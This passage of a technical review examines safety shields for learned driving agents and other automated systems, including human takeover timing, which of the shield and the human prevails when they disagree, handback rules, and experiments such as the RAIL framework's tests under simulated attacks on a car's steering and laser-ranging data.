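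Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Human Responses to Network Latency in Level 4 Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, found a clear loss of control when the connection was unstable. Six trained operators drove simulated cars carrying 51 participants as passengers, and in each drive another vehicle cut in. On the unstable connection, the round trip averaged 300 milliseconds and varied by 100 either way, and 2 per cent of data packets were lost. Strong steering inputs rose from 55 to 76 per cent, which Han and colleagues interpret as over-correction. Lane invasions in the minute before the other vehicle cut in rose from an average of 14.7 to 23.8. The delay, its variation and the packet loss always occurred together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Varying delay may be harder to handle than constant delay, which a driver can learn to allow for.

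A real car adds further delays. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) reports a lag of up to 750 milliseconds between a remote driver's steering command and the car's response, and describes the system as safe only below 20 km/h. The example car, moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h), would travel another 15 metres during that lag. Remote staff are therefore better able to guide a stopped car than to rescue one at speed.

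### Why it is too late to wait for the shield

At 20 m/s, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to respond travels 50 metres before the car starts to slow, and braking takes another 25, so they must notice the danger from at least 75 metres away. If they wait for the shield to brake at 27 metres and it doesn't, the car hits the obstacle at full speed before they can respond. Even a driver who responds in 0.87 seconds would hit it at nearly 16 m/s. Waiting for a barrier function that starts to brake gently at 44 metres would still leave the slower driver too little room, because they need 50 metres just to respond.

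To prevent the crash, the driver must therefore brake before the shield would have acted, when they can't yet know whether it will work. This means the driver can't be a backup in the ordinary engineering sense, a part that takes over once the first has failed.

Drivers who rely on their own judgement probably would brake in time. Wang and Zhou fitted a formula to how drivers braked after 822 takeovers:

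a = 3.21 v⁰·⁷⁴ s⁻⁰·²² Λ

Here a is the deceleration, v is the car's speed, s is the gap and Λ is the closing speed divided by the gap, which Wang and Zhou call looming. (The full version includes a delay of about a third of a second.) For the example car at 75 metres, the formula gives roughly 3 m/s². This is a rough guide, because Wang and Zhou fitted the formula to drivers who kept following another vehicle, whereas the car ahead here has stopped. It suggests that a typical driver would already be braking firmly 2.4 seconds before a last-resort shield would intervene.

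Drivers were also more likely to take over when the automation let the car close in faster than this formula predicts. For each extra 0.01 per second of looming, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second were about 20 per cent higher. A last-resort shield permits this kind of approach, so an attentive driver will often brake first and never find out whether the shield would have worked. But a driver who has learned to wait because the shield always brakes will react too late if it fails.

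### How a good shield can weaken supervision

A better shield leaves its supervisor less to do, which could make them worse at taking over. Takeovers become rare, so people lose practice. The remaining takeovers are late and difficult because the shield has already handled the easy cases. Supervision becomes dull, so attention drifts. If the shield also intervenes when nothing is wrong, people may learn to ignore it or switch it off. Experimental support for these claims varies.

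Practice makes people faster at taking over, at least over short periods. Zhang and colleagues found that people were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Anticipating the request saved about half a second, although few studies tested this. Participants in Liang and colleagues' experiment had a ten-minute practice drive and then nine takeovers, each within a minute of the automation starting. Someone who supervises a good shield may go months without a takeover, and when one comes it will resemble the first trial more than the ninth. Laboratory averages are therefore probably optimistic, but these experiments do not measure how much skill people lose over months.

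People take over faster under time pressure, as Zhang and colleagues found when they compared urgent and relaxed takeovers, but they drive worse afterwards. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, drivers with less time left braked harder and came closer to a collision.

Wang and Zhou's recordings suggest why the remaining takeovers may be difficult. They reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers, and in 323 the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In about 30 per cent of those 323, the vehicle was visible on video but was missing from the car's recorded data, or appeared there late or inconsistently. The recordings don't show why. But a shield that relied on the same data could have missed the vehicle too, leaving the driver with the cases the sensors handle worst.

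The evidence on attention is less direct. Holding a phone slows people down considerably. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which tired drivers given 5 seconds' warning braked harder and were more likely to crash than alert ones. Azimi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that long periods of passive monitoring reduce vigilance and slow takeovers, but their own experiment varied distraction directly. These studies show that inattention makes takeovers worse, but none compared a good shield with a poor one, so they don't show how much inattention a shield causes. Oh and colleagues did see signs of over-reliance among drivers who used their racing shield.

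The case against false interventions rests mostly on arithmetic and on reports such as the Auto GCAS pilot's warning about false fly-ups. Suppose a driver meets one real emergency every 100,000 kilometres, and the shield catches all of them but also brakes for a shadow every 10,000 kilometres. Ten of every eleven interventions are false. If the designers halve the rate of false braking, five of every six are still false. A driver who always presses the accelerator against the braking will usually be right, but in a real emergency this will be a wrong release, an override that lifts a restriction the shield had imposed correctly.

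There is little experimental evidence on this point. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when a takeover request comes long before drivers need to act, they treat it as a false alarm and then pay less attention. Their own experiment did not include false alarms, so it does not show how many a driver will tolerate before switching a system off.

### Earlier warnings, displays and explanations

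Tests on people show that the benefit of earlier warnings has a limit. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment on two-stage warnings in which drivers preferred an interval of 7 seconds between the stages. At 9 seconds, they paid more attention to their other activities. Liang and colleagues propose a rule that adapts to the driver by predicting the takeover time and adding 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. Compared with the warning times participants said they wanted, the rule's average error was 13 per cent smaller than that of a fixed 7 seconds. However, nobody drove with the rule in that study.

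For a driver who needs 2.5 seconds, the rule gives 8.85 seconds of warning, or 177 metres at 20 m/s. A last-resort shield would not need to act at that distance, and the driving policy would usually brake in time without help. Most such warnings would therefore be unnecessary, and drivers learn to ignore unnecessary warnings. Early warnings make more sense when the system can predict well ahead that it will need a person. *When there is no rush to take over* tested a three-stage request (information, warning and command) on 32 people in a simulator, for the predictable case of leaving a motorway.

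The form of a warning also affects how quickly people take over. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates takeover alerts with a 64.7 per cent reduction in takeover time and head-up displays with a 14.8 per cent reduction. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from alerts, 0.58 seconds, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

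Engineers have tried giving remote drivers predictive displays, which show where the car probably is now instead of where it appears in the delayed video. In Brudnak's simulation with a 500-millisecond delay, such a display reduced deviation from the path by 35 per cent. Musicant and colleagues tested a 150-millisecond delay and found that a predictive display made no significant difference, probably because people were already coping well.

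None of these displays shows what a shield is doing, and one that did could help with the timing problem on the example road. If the screen showed an empty lane while the driver could see a stopped car 75 metres ahead, the driver would know that the shield had not detected it and could still brake. The driver would have to watch both the screen and the road, though, and greater awareness does not always lead to better takeovers. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reviews research in which more aware drivers got their hands back on the wheel sooner but did not consistently take over sooner or drive better afterwards. Spare mental capacity seemed to matter more.

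A shield can also explain its decisions. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, generate explanations at three levels of detail. In their example, a car is 4 metres from an object and the shield has blocked "keep the same speed":

1. The first level classifies the situation as safe, critical, dangerous or unsafe. Here it is critical, meaning that some actions are too risky, because the object is between 3 and 10 metres away.
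2. The second level shows which actions the shield allows. Only braking is safe, because the distance is under 5 metres.
3. The third level shows what the blocked action would lead to. After one more step at the same speed the gap would be 2 metres, and even braking would then end in a collision within two steps.

The first two levels are decision trees, which are short series of yes-or-no questions about the situation. For a simulated three-lane motorway with variable speed, the shield is a table of 232,216 entries, while the first tree has 57 nodes (questions and answers) and the second averages about 45.

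Rieder and colleagues measured the size of the explanations but left a user study for future work, so it isn't known whether people understand them or supervise better with them. Speed could also be a problem, because the computer took about two seconds to learn a tree in their grid-world tests, and the example car covers 40 metres in that time. The trees are therefore more useful for training drivers or reviewing an incident than for deciding what to do on the road, unless engineers compute them in advance. An explanation also comes from the shield's own model, so it will classify the situation as safe if the sensors have missed the stopped car.

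Wang and Zhou argue that a car should keep assessing the risk of collision after its automation has switched off, because the danger often grows in the seconds after a takeover, while the driver's braking is still building up. Existing brake-assist systems already add force when a driver brakes too weakly. A shield that stayed on through the takeover could do the same, but it might also brake when the driver was trying to accelerate into the next lane.

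## When the shield and the human disagree, which should prevail?

If a driver presses the accelerator while the shield is braking, the car receives two conflicting commands. The authority order, which ranks the human and the shield, determines which command reaches the actuators. Designers can let the shield check the human as well as the agent, let the human overrule the shield, average the commands, or change the ranking with the situation.

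### Four ways to combine the commands

Let u_a be the agent's command and u_h the human's. S(x, u) is the command the shield issues when it receives u in state x. A selector, H(u, u_h), outputs u_h if the human has given a command and u otherwise.

In a shield-last order, the human's command replaces the agent's, and the shield checks whichever it receives:

u = S(x, H(u_a, u_h)).

If the shield prevails, its guarantee fully holds, because it covers commands from any source, including the driver. The conditions on the rule, the model and the sensors still apply. The drawback is that the driver can't override the shield when it intervenes by mistake.

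The person's influence also has to reach the machine through S, but someone who pushes a robot arm by hand bypasses S. *A Barrier Pair Method for Safe Human-Robot Shared Autonomy* (He, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2021) presents controllers that keep a simulated arm safe under any push up to a fixed strength. The guarantee does not cover stronger pushes.

In a human-last order, the shield checks only the agent:

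u = H(S(x, u_a), u_h).

The guarantee now lasts only until the person gives a command. Its proof works one step at a time. If the machine is in the safe set and the shield issues the command, the next state is also in the safe set, so the same argument applies to the following step. One unchecked command can take the machine out of the safe set, and the proof then no longer applies. Suppose the shield starts braking at 26 metres and the driver overrules it for a single cycle. The gap falls to 24 metres, but the car needs 25 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 4 m/s even with full braking from then on. If the driver overrules the shield for three cycles, or 0.3 seconds, the car hits at about 9 m/s.

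Many overrides do no such damage. If the shield brakes needlessly early, at 60 metres, the driver can overrule it for one second and still leave 40 metres, which is enough to stop. The guarantee can therefore resume after an override if the machine is still inside the safe set, but a human-last design does not ensure that it will be.

A blending order averages the two commands:

u = (1 − α)u_h + αS(x, u_a).

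The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the automatic system's share. The guarantee generally does not survive, even if both commands are safe.

Under a switching order, the shield acts last in some situations and the human acts last in others. Airbus (2023) describes an example in its airliners, whose computers limit what the pilot can command. The limits remain after any single system failure, but some or all of them can disappear after certain multiple failures. The guarantee holds only in situations where the shield acts last, and only if the machine is inside the safe set when it enters them. The system must also identify the situation correctly, which it may fail to do.

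### How two safe commands can average to a crash

Suppose a car must pass at least 2 metres to one side of an obstacle's centre, and the lanes on both sides are empty. The driver aims 2.5 metres to the left, while the agent aims 2.5 metres to the right with the shield's approval. Either path is safe, but averaging them with equal weights sends the car straight into the obstacle. The car hits the obstacle for any α between 0.1 and 0.9, because the averaged path passes less than 2 metres from the centre.

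The safe steering commands have a gap in the middle, so a weighted average of two safe commands can be unsafe. Mathematically, the safe set is not convex. For braking at 26 metres, however, the safe decelerations form one unbroken range from just under 4 to 8 m/s², so any average of two safe commands is also safe.

Checking each command before blending doesn't help, since both would pass. The check has to come afterwards:

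u = S(x, (1 − α)u_h + αu_a).

*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) applies this arrangement to a remotely operated robot arm. The software blends the operator's target position with the automatic system's. It then finds the joint angles that bring the arm closest to the blended position, while a barrier function limits how fast the arm may approach an obstacle. This does not strictly guarantee safety, because the numerical solver meets the limit only to within a tolerance and the reasoning depends on movements being small.

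Guler and colleagues also reduce α as the two target positions move apart. On the example road, a steep enough reduction would give the driver nearly all the control, and the car would pass on the left. Without a later check by the shield, the car would then be only as safe as the driver's steering. With equal weights, that check would prevent the crash, but the shield would receive the command "straight ahead" and have to choose a side or brake, even though the driver and the agent each had a workable plan.

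### Which order fails in which case

When the shield and the human disagree, one, both or neither of their commands may keep everyone safe. The blend in this table averages the shield's command with the driver's, without any further check.

| Case | Example | Shield last | Human last | Blending | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Shield brakes for a stopped car; driver steers into an empty lane | Safe, but may prevent the lane change | Safe | Can fail | Safe |
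| Shield right, human wrong | Driver mistakes a real emergency for a false alarm and accelerates | Safe | Fails | Can fail | Fails if it favours the human |
| Shield wrong, human right | Shield brakes for a shadow with a lorry close behind; driver accelerates | Fails | Safe | Can fail | Fails if it favours the shield |
| Both wrong | Shield brakes for the same shadow; driver swerves towards a motorcycle that neither has detected | Fails | Fails | Can fail | Fails |

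Blending the shield's and the driver's commands can fail in every row. If the driver wrongly presses the accelerator at 26 metres, weighting the two commands equally gives at most half of full braking, and the car hits the obstacle at nearly 14 m/s. When both the shield and the driver are wrong, choosing between them doesn't help, so the designers have to rely on something else, such as a lower speed.

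The table omits cases where the shield misses a hazard, because they usually cause no disagreement. If the sensors fail to detect the stopped car and the driver brakes, the shield lets the braking through, even under a shield-last order. Shield priority does harm only when the shield rejects a command that was safe, or safer than the shield's replacement.

### Rules in cars, airliners and fighters

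Regulators and manufacturers have already had to decide whether people or automatic safeguards take priority. The systems below check human drivers and pilots and involve no learned agent.

*UN Regulation No. 152* (2020) governs automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. Its original text requires the system to demand at least 5 m/s² of braking when it detects an imminent collision. If the system can predict a collision with a vehicle ahead early enough, it must also warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before braking. The driver can interrupt the warning or the braking with any "positive action" that shows awareness of the emergency, such as flooring the accelerator or operating the indicator. The manufacturer must list these actions when it applies for approval.

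This arrangement gives the human the final say if they pass a test of awareness, but they can easily pass it by accident. A driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake sends the same signal as one who has checked that the road is clear.

Turning the system off altogether is harder. If the manufacturer provides an off switch, it must require at least two deliberate actions, and the switch must not work above 10 km/h. The system must also come back on the next time someone starts the car. The equivalent rule for lorries and buses, published on EUR-Lex, also lets the driver override the system by a conscious action. Under both rules, false braking should not be so common that it encourages drivers to switch the system off.

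Governments are reconsidering the rules for emergency braking in cars. According to UNECE's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), an extract from the records of a UN working party, France raised false braking and driver intervention after its authorities received hundreds of reports. The carmakers' representative replied that pressing the accelerator is already one way to suppress unwanted braking. The working party has approved a proposal by Germany and Japan, listed in UNECE's *AEBS* (2026), for a group to revise the regulation.

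Flight-envelope protection keeps an airliner within the speeds, angles and loads it can withstand. Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed while they are active. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2014), describes a system on the Airbus A350 that stops the pilot from exceeding the load limit, even on purpose. The limit must allow at least 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity) at normal speeds with the flaps retracted.

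The Boeing 777 has soft limits instead. As the aircraft approaches one, the pilot gets warnings and the controls become heavier, but a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can still pull 5 g if necessary (Aviation Today, 1999). The article quotes Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked for a pilots' association, as arguing that overloading an aircraft does less damage than flying it into the ground.

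The FAA acknowledges that some pilots had come to count on this extra capacity in extreme emergencies, such as avoiding a collision, but it found no safety reason to forbid hard limits. It adds that pilots may feel freer to move the stick all the way if they know the system will protect the structure. A hard limit could therefore help a pilot reach the aircraft's maximum allowed performance quickly, even though it lowers that maximum.

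The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) for the A321neo XLR notes that pilots may or may not be able to override envelope-protection limits, depending on the design. Either way, the limits must not interfere with emergency manoeuvres or hinder recovery from an abnormal attitude. Airbus reports 89 per cent fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection, but this group includes the Boeing 777 and 787, whose limits pilots can override. The figure therefore can't show that hard limits work better than soft ones.

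Auto GCAS, the fighter system that pulls an aircraft up before it hits the ground, treats small stick movements differently from a decision to switch it off. *Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a magazine account of flight tests in 1998, reports that the test team at first let pilots override the recovery at any time with the stick, because pilots insisted on having the final say. The team then found that an override of just 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet more height, so it locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery. The pilot could still pull up harder, within the aircraft's aerodynamic limits, and could shut the system off with a paddle switch or by pushing with 19 pounds of force.

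This combines two orders of authority. The shield overrules ordinary roll and yaw commands, but the pilot can override it entirely through a separate, deliberate action. Fabara (2012) reports in *Keeping the warfighter safe* that the version the Air Force was preparing for service also let the pilot end a recovery at any time.

The developers considered the pilot's ability to intervene part of safety. Skoog, in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, ranks "do no harm" first among the design criteria, above even "do not impede the pilot", and says the system should act only if it is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists three requirements for a recovery: it must not injure the pilot or damage the aircraft's structure, must not cause uncontrollable flight, and must let the pilot intervene.

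LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) studied a version for light aircraft in the FAA-sponsored *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*. They also require a manual disconnect, because the system will sometimes activate wrongly. To discourage pilots from disconnecting it when they shouldn't, they recommend that the visual warning stay on after a disconnect for as long as the ground remains a threat.

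### The case for the human

A person can act on facts missing from the shield's model, such as a lorry close behind or a police officer's signal. If the shield prevails, the person can't use that knowledge when the two disagree. Designers can add each new exception to the model once they learn of it, but that doesn't help the first driver who encounters it.

When a person knows something the shield doesn't, that knowledge often calls for more caution, and a shield that checks commands last usually lets a more cautious command through. The conflict is over commands that the shield classifies as dangerous. Overriding the shield helps only if the person is right about the danger and acts in time, but people also misjudge unfamiliar situations and may have a second or less to decide.

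Accountability is a separate reason to let the human prevail. It seems unfair to blame a driver for a crash when the car blocked the driver's attempt to avoid it. If the law holds the driver responsible, the driver should be able to override the shield. But an override that nobody could use in time leaves the driver responsible without giving them control. A manufacturer could instead lock the driver out and accept responsibility for what the shield does, which would at least put the blame on the party whose system made the decision.

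### The case for the shield

The shield reacts faster than the human, and near the edge of the safe set a fraction of a second decides the outcome. The 1998 tests support giving the shield priority, because brief inputs from conscious, highly trained pilots made recoveries worse. The rescue of the F-16 student who passed out over Arizona shows the shield's speed but is weaker evidence for its priority. An unconscious pilot gives no commands, so a system that gave the human final authority would also have saved the student.

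Giving the shield priority also protects against drivers who confuse the pedals, have learned to treat every intervention as false, or mean to cause a crash. Even if ten of every eleven interventions are false, obeying them all does less harm than ignoring them all when one ignored emergency is more than ten times as harmful as one needless stop.

However, the shield's speed is a reason to let it act first, and a person can still have a way to release it afterwards. People can also misuse the shield, just as they can misuse an override. Someone who knows that a car will never drive towards a pedestrian can trap its passengers by standing in front of it. If a sensor fault made the shield brake on a railway crossing, passengers who couldn't override it would have no way to move the car.

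Whether the shield or the human should prevail depends more on how much time remains and how much harm a wrong release could do than on which is generally more reliable. At 20 m/s and 26 metres from an obstacle, a single mistaken cycle makes a crash unavoidable, so there is a strong case for ignoring an ordinary press of the accelerator. At walking pace, full braking stops the example car in about 15 centimetres, so a driver should be able to creep past a plastic bag misclassified as a rock while the shield stays active for other obstacles.

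The arrangement in the F-16 tests suits most machines between these extremes. The shield overrules ordinary commands that would weaken its response, but the person can always strengthen that response, and can override the shield with a separate action that is hard to perform by accident. Because the person may override the shield wrongly, this arrangement lacks the unconditional guarantee of a shield-last order. For machines with a reliable safe stop and nobody on board, designers may reasonably prefer that guarantee to a human override.

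### Handing control back

Once an override or a fallback has ended, something has to take control again. LeClair and colleagues compare four ways to finish an automatic recovery in a light aircraft before the pilot resumes:

- The aircraft keeps climbing on the heading it had when the danger cleared. They recommend this, because that heading is probably the best escape route and the intervention is as short as possible.
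- The autopilot disengages and the pilot takes over at once, as in the F-16 and F-35. They recommend this only for some missions, since a pilot who is still confused may fly back towards the ground.
- The aircraft levels off. They advise against this, because high ground that triggered the recovery may still be ahead.
- The aircraft completes the manoeuvre it had begun. They advise against this too. If a 180-degree turn clears the danger after 45 degrees, the rest of the turn may lead to a new one.

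The end of the immediate danger is therefore not enough to justify a handback. The next controller also needs a state from which it can continue safely. For a learned agent, the conditions behind the shield's guarantee suggest four checks:

1. The machine is inside the safe set, with some margin to spare.
2. The sensors are giving reliable readings. LeClair and colleagues would have their system go into standby when its position, altitude or airspeed data become too poor.
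3. The agent has up-to-date observations, is in the kind of situation it was trained for, and is proposing a command that the shield would allow.
4. The person has released the controls on purpose and knows that the agent is taking over.

The margin in the first check prevents control from passing rapidly back and forth between the shield and the agent. If the shield returns control as soon as V, the remaining safety margin, reaches zero, the agent may propose the same unsafe command and trigger another intervention in the next cycle. A designer could instead have the shield keep control until the agent could hold its speed without violating the barrier function's condition, which at 20 m/s and γ = 0.9 requires a gap of at least 45 metres.

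The shield can't always refuse a handback. If the driver lets go only 20 metres from the obstacle, the car is already outside the safe set, but leaving it without a controller would be worse. The shield should then apply its fallback at once and prevent the agent from taking control. Full braking would still cut the impact speed from 20 m/s to about 9 m/s.

A shield that someone has switched off also needs to restart from a safe state. The UN regulation requires emergency braking to come back on when the driver next starts the car, which is normally stationary at that point. If the shield came back on at speed, the car might already be outside the safe set, or the shield might brake hard in the middle of a manoeuvre the driver had planned without it.

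## What did experiments with both a shield and a human find?

Few experiments have put a shield and a person in control of the same machine, and the person's role varies. In a racing study and a robot-arm study, a person issues the commands and a shield corrects them, so these studies show how people respond to a shield. In a study of a system called RAIL, a learned policy drives a car, a shield modifies its commands, and a person can overrule the result.

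### Racing drivers with two kinds of shield

Oh and colleagues compared a last-resort filter with a smoother one built on a barrier function in a racing simulator study of 83 people. Each person drove a GT3 race car around Silverstone with a slower car to overtake. They drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes in their assigned condition, and another five without help. In the middle session, 29 people had the smooth filter, 29 had the last-resort filter, and 25 had none. Everyone was told only that they might receive AI assistance, so believing they were being helped should have affected all three groups.

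Both filters used the same neural network to estimate danger and differed only in how they intervened. The smooth filter blended the driver's command with the fallback's. It tested 2,000 commands on a straight line between the two and issued the one closest to the driver's that passed a safety check. Searching the whole range of commands was less safe in practice because the network's estimates contained errors.

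The smooth filter intervened during 30.3 per cent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 per cent for the last-resort filter, but it changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 against 0.305). The table shows the middle-session results for drivers with the smooth filter.

| Measure | Compared with no filter | Compared with the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| All failures per minute | Significantly fewer | Fewer, not significant |
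| Leaving the track | Significantly less often | Less often, not significant |
| Collisions when close to the other car | Fewer, not significant | Fewer, not significant |
| Confidence in driving safely | Significantly higher | Higher, not significant |
| Sense of control | Lower, not significant | Significantly higher |
| Overall satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

Drivers felt more in control with the filter that intervened more often, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of how intrusive a shield feels. A barrier function's early corrections may bother people less than their frequency suggests. But racing drivers spend much of their time near the limit, so they can usually see why a correction came. The experiment does not show how people would react to the same corrections on an empty motorway.

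The filter most clearly helped keep drivers on the track, where the boundary is fixed and known. Collisions with another driver are harder to guard against. Oh and colleagues did not train their network against a hostile opponent, because a filter that expected one would have made overtaking impossible. They also suspect that the collision count without the filter was too low, because drivers who overtook in unsuitable places often avoided the other car but then ran off the track.

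The group without a filter also rated the "AI Assistant", although they didn't have one. They gave it significantly lower scores for trustworthiness and competence than the smooth filter received. The last-resort filter's scores fell in between and did not differ significantly from either.

The third session was meant to reveal over-reliance. Drivers who had never had a filter kept improving their lap times, while both filter groups were fastest in the second session and slowed in the third, when they were slightly slower than the group without a filter. None of these differences was significant, and the slowdown may have another explanation. Every failure restarted the car from a standstill, so a filter that prevented failures also saved time. Drivers would lose that advantage in the third session even if they had learned as much as the others.

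Nobody in the study could overrule a shield, so the study tested only setups where the shield acts last. It can't show how often drivers would have overruled the shield or how often they would have been right to do so.

### A robot arm with a shield after the blend

In the robot-arm study, Guler and colleagues varied both the shield and the automatic assistance, with a person in control throughout. Ten people wore virtual-reality headsets and used hand controllers to move a simulated seven-joint arm. They had to pick up three cubes and put them in a basket without hitting the clutter around it.

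The software handled obstacles in one of three ways: it ignored them, penalised closeness to them, or enforced a barrier function, a method called BarrierIK. It also either followed the person's target position alone or blended it with its own. Each person tried all six combinations in random order, five times each. A trial failed if it took more than three minutes, involved more than five collisions, or ended with an object dropped out of reach.

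The success rate was around 80 per cent in most conditions and lower when the software combined blending with the closeness penalty. Blending tended to increase the arm's collisions when there was no barrier function to act as a shield, as one would expect if averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. Adding the barrier function reduced collisions in the blended conditions, but the arm had the fewest collisions with the barrier function and no blending.

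The sample is too small to settle either point. Each condition had 50 trials. If the trials were independent, two conditions with the same true success rate of 80 per cent could differ by about 16 percentage points by chance alone. Guler and colleagues do not claim that any two conditions differed significantly in collisions.

The ratings are also uncertain. The paper's abstract reports higher perceived safety and trust when the barrier function and blending were used together, and an overall preference for that combination. But in the results, no two conditions differed significantly in the combined ratings. People's rankings fell into two groups, with some preferring neither assistance nor obstacle avoidance and others preferring both blending and the barrier function.

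Separate tests without a person gave the clearest effect sizes. In these tests, the arm followed a fixed path through a shelf 40 times per condition. The path was deliberately set to intersect the edges of the shelf's frame.

| Average collisions per run | Ignoring obstacles | Penalty for closeness | Barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow shelf | 44.1 | 19.3 | 16.8 |
| Moving obstacles | 13.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

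Compared with no collision avoidance, the barrier function cut collisions by 62 per cent on the shelf and 85 per cent among moving obstacles. It did not clearly prevent more collisions than the penalty did, though its contacts were shorter and shallower. It also made the joints move less smoothly, which could itself cause harm when a robot is handling fragile objects.

### How RAIL combines a learned driver, a shield and a person

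Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, built RAIL to cope with both ordinary hazards and attacks on a car's electronics. In every control cycle it computes a risk score from three warning signs:

risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3r₁)(1 − 0.4r₂)(1 − 0.3r₃)

Each r lies between 0 and 1. The first, r₁, rises when the car's actual path curves differently from the planned one, which may mean someone has tampered with the steering. The second, r₂, rises as a collision gets closer. The third, r₃, rises when the laser-ranging data look unlike normal data. The shield acts when the risk exceeds 0.3.

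The formula is meant to let one strong warning raise the score, but the published weights limit this. If the steering warning is at its maximum and the others are at zero, the risk is exactly 0.3, which does not exceed the threshold. The same is true of the laser warning, so neither can trigger the shield unless another warning is also above zero.

The collision warning can trigger the shield alone if r₂ exceeds 0.75. RAIL calculates it as

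r₂ = exp(−T/τ),

where T is the time to collision and τ is a time scale chosen by the designer. At 20 m/s, the example car must start braking when T is 1.35 seconds. For r₂ to reach 0.75 by then, τ would have to be at least 4.7 seconds. Wasif and colleagues don't report their value. The score isn't based on stopping distance, so a suitable τ at one speed may be too short at a higher one.

Once the risk is above the threshold, RAIL blends the policy's command a with a safer one, ã:

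u = (1 − α)a + αã

The shield's share α grows with a smoothed version of the risk score, and a limiter prevents sudden jumps. A small learning program chooses which of several simple shields supplies the safer command. These shields might restrict steering, add braking or cap the speed. The program's reward is higher if no human takeover follows within a set time, and lower if the shield changed the command a lot.

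The person therefore helps to train the shield. This is useful if they take over whenever there is danger and only then. But if a distracted supervisor fails to take over, the program records a success, even if the car was in danger. The shield's quality therefore depends on how attentive its human backup is.

In RAIL, the person can override the blended command at any time. This human-last order has no safety guarantee, so RAIL has to be judged by its results.

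### The human-in-the-loop baselines

Wasif and colleagues compared RAIL with two earlier methods that use a person but no shield. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced HACO, in which a policy learns to drive a simulated car while a person at a steering wheel presses a paddle to take over when they see danger. The policy learns from these takeovers without a reward from the environment. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) added a penalty for disturbing the traffic behind the car.

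In both methods the person controlled the car for roughly a quarter of the 30,000 training steps, over about an hour. The policies then drove on unfamiliar roads with nobody supervising. These tests measure what a policy has learned from a person, not how well the person protects it on the road.

The person made training safer. Li and colleagues counted about 30 safety violations while training HACO, compared with about 2,770 for the best-performing conventional method. Most of that difference came from HACO needing far less driving to learn. The conventional method trained for a million steps and had about 2.8 violations per thousand steps, compared with about 1.0 for HACO.

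### Results under attack

RAIL's strongest results come from tests with two simulated attacks. In the first, an attacker adds a false amount to the steering or acceleration command, up to half of full scale, for five seconds in every thirty. In the second, the attacker makes a phantom obstacle appear 4 metres ahead in the laser-ranging data. The table gives the proportion of episodes with each outcome. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was trained without a person or a shield.

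| Attack | Method | Reached the goal safely | Human took over | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False commands | PPO | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| False commands | HACO | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| False commands | HAIM-DRL | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| False commands | RAIL | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Phantom obstacle | PPO | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Phantom obstacle | HACO | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Phantom obstacle | HAIM-DRL | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
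| Phantom obstacle | RAIL | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Under false commands, RAIL halved human takeovers compared with HAIM-DRL, the better of the two human-in-the-loop baselines, and nearly halved successful attacks. The drop in both suggests that the shield dealt with some attacks before the person had to. If the supervisor had simply become less attentive, takeovers would also have fallen, but successful attacks should have risen.

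Wasif and colleagues inject the false command after the policy but before the shield, which favours RAIL because the shield can still correct it. Suppose the attacker adds 10 degrees of steering, about the largest error in the test, and the shield's share α is 0.8. Only a fifth of the error, or 2 degrees, gets through the blend. If the attacker injected the false command between the shield and the steering motor, all 10 degrees would reach the wheels. The shield might detect the wrong path and steer against it in later cycles, but Wasif and colleagues did not test this.

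The figures also seem inconsistent. By the paper's definitions, an episode is a success if the car reaches its goal without a collision or leaving the road, and an attack succeeds if the episode ends in either failure. No episode can be both, so the two rates should add up to at most 1, but under false commands they add up to 1.27 for HAIM-DRL and 1.33 for HACO. Wasif and colleagues may have counted the two rates over different sets of episodes. Until that is clear, the size of RAIL's advantage is uncertain.

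The paper also does not report how many people supervised the cars or how they decided to take over. A nervous supervisor might take over in many more attacks than a calm one, so takeover rates from different supervisors would not be comparable.

### Results in ordinary driving

Without an attack, RAIL was hardly safer than the human-in-the-loop baselines. It averaged 0.75 safety violations per test episode, compared with 0.76 for HAIM-DRL and 0.78 for HACO. The 0.01 gap between RAIL and HAIM-DRL is much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.28 across HAIM-DRL's runs. Both reached the destination in 85 per cent of episodes. Violations during training were also almost the same, at about 29 for RAIL and 30 for the others.

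Even this comparison may not be like for like, although Wasif and colleagues state that all methods used the same observations. Their averages and standard deviations for HACO and HAIM-DRL are identical to those Huang and colleagues published two years earlier, which suggests that they reused those results. Huang and colleagues' cars used 240 distance readings to sense their surroundings, while RAIL's used 72.

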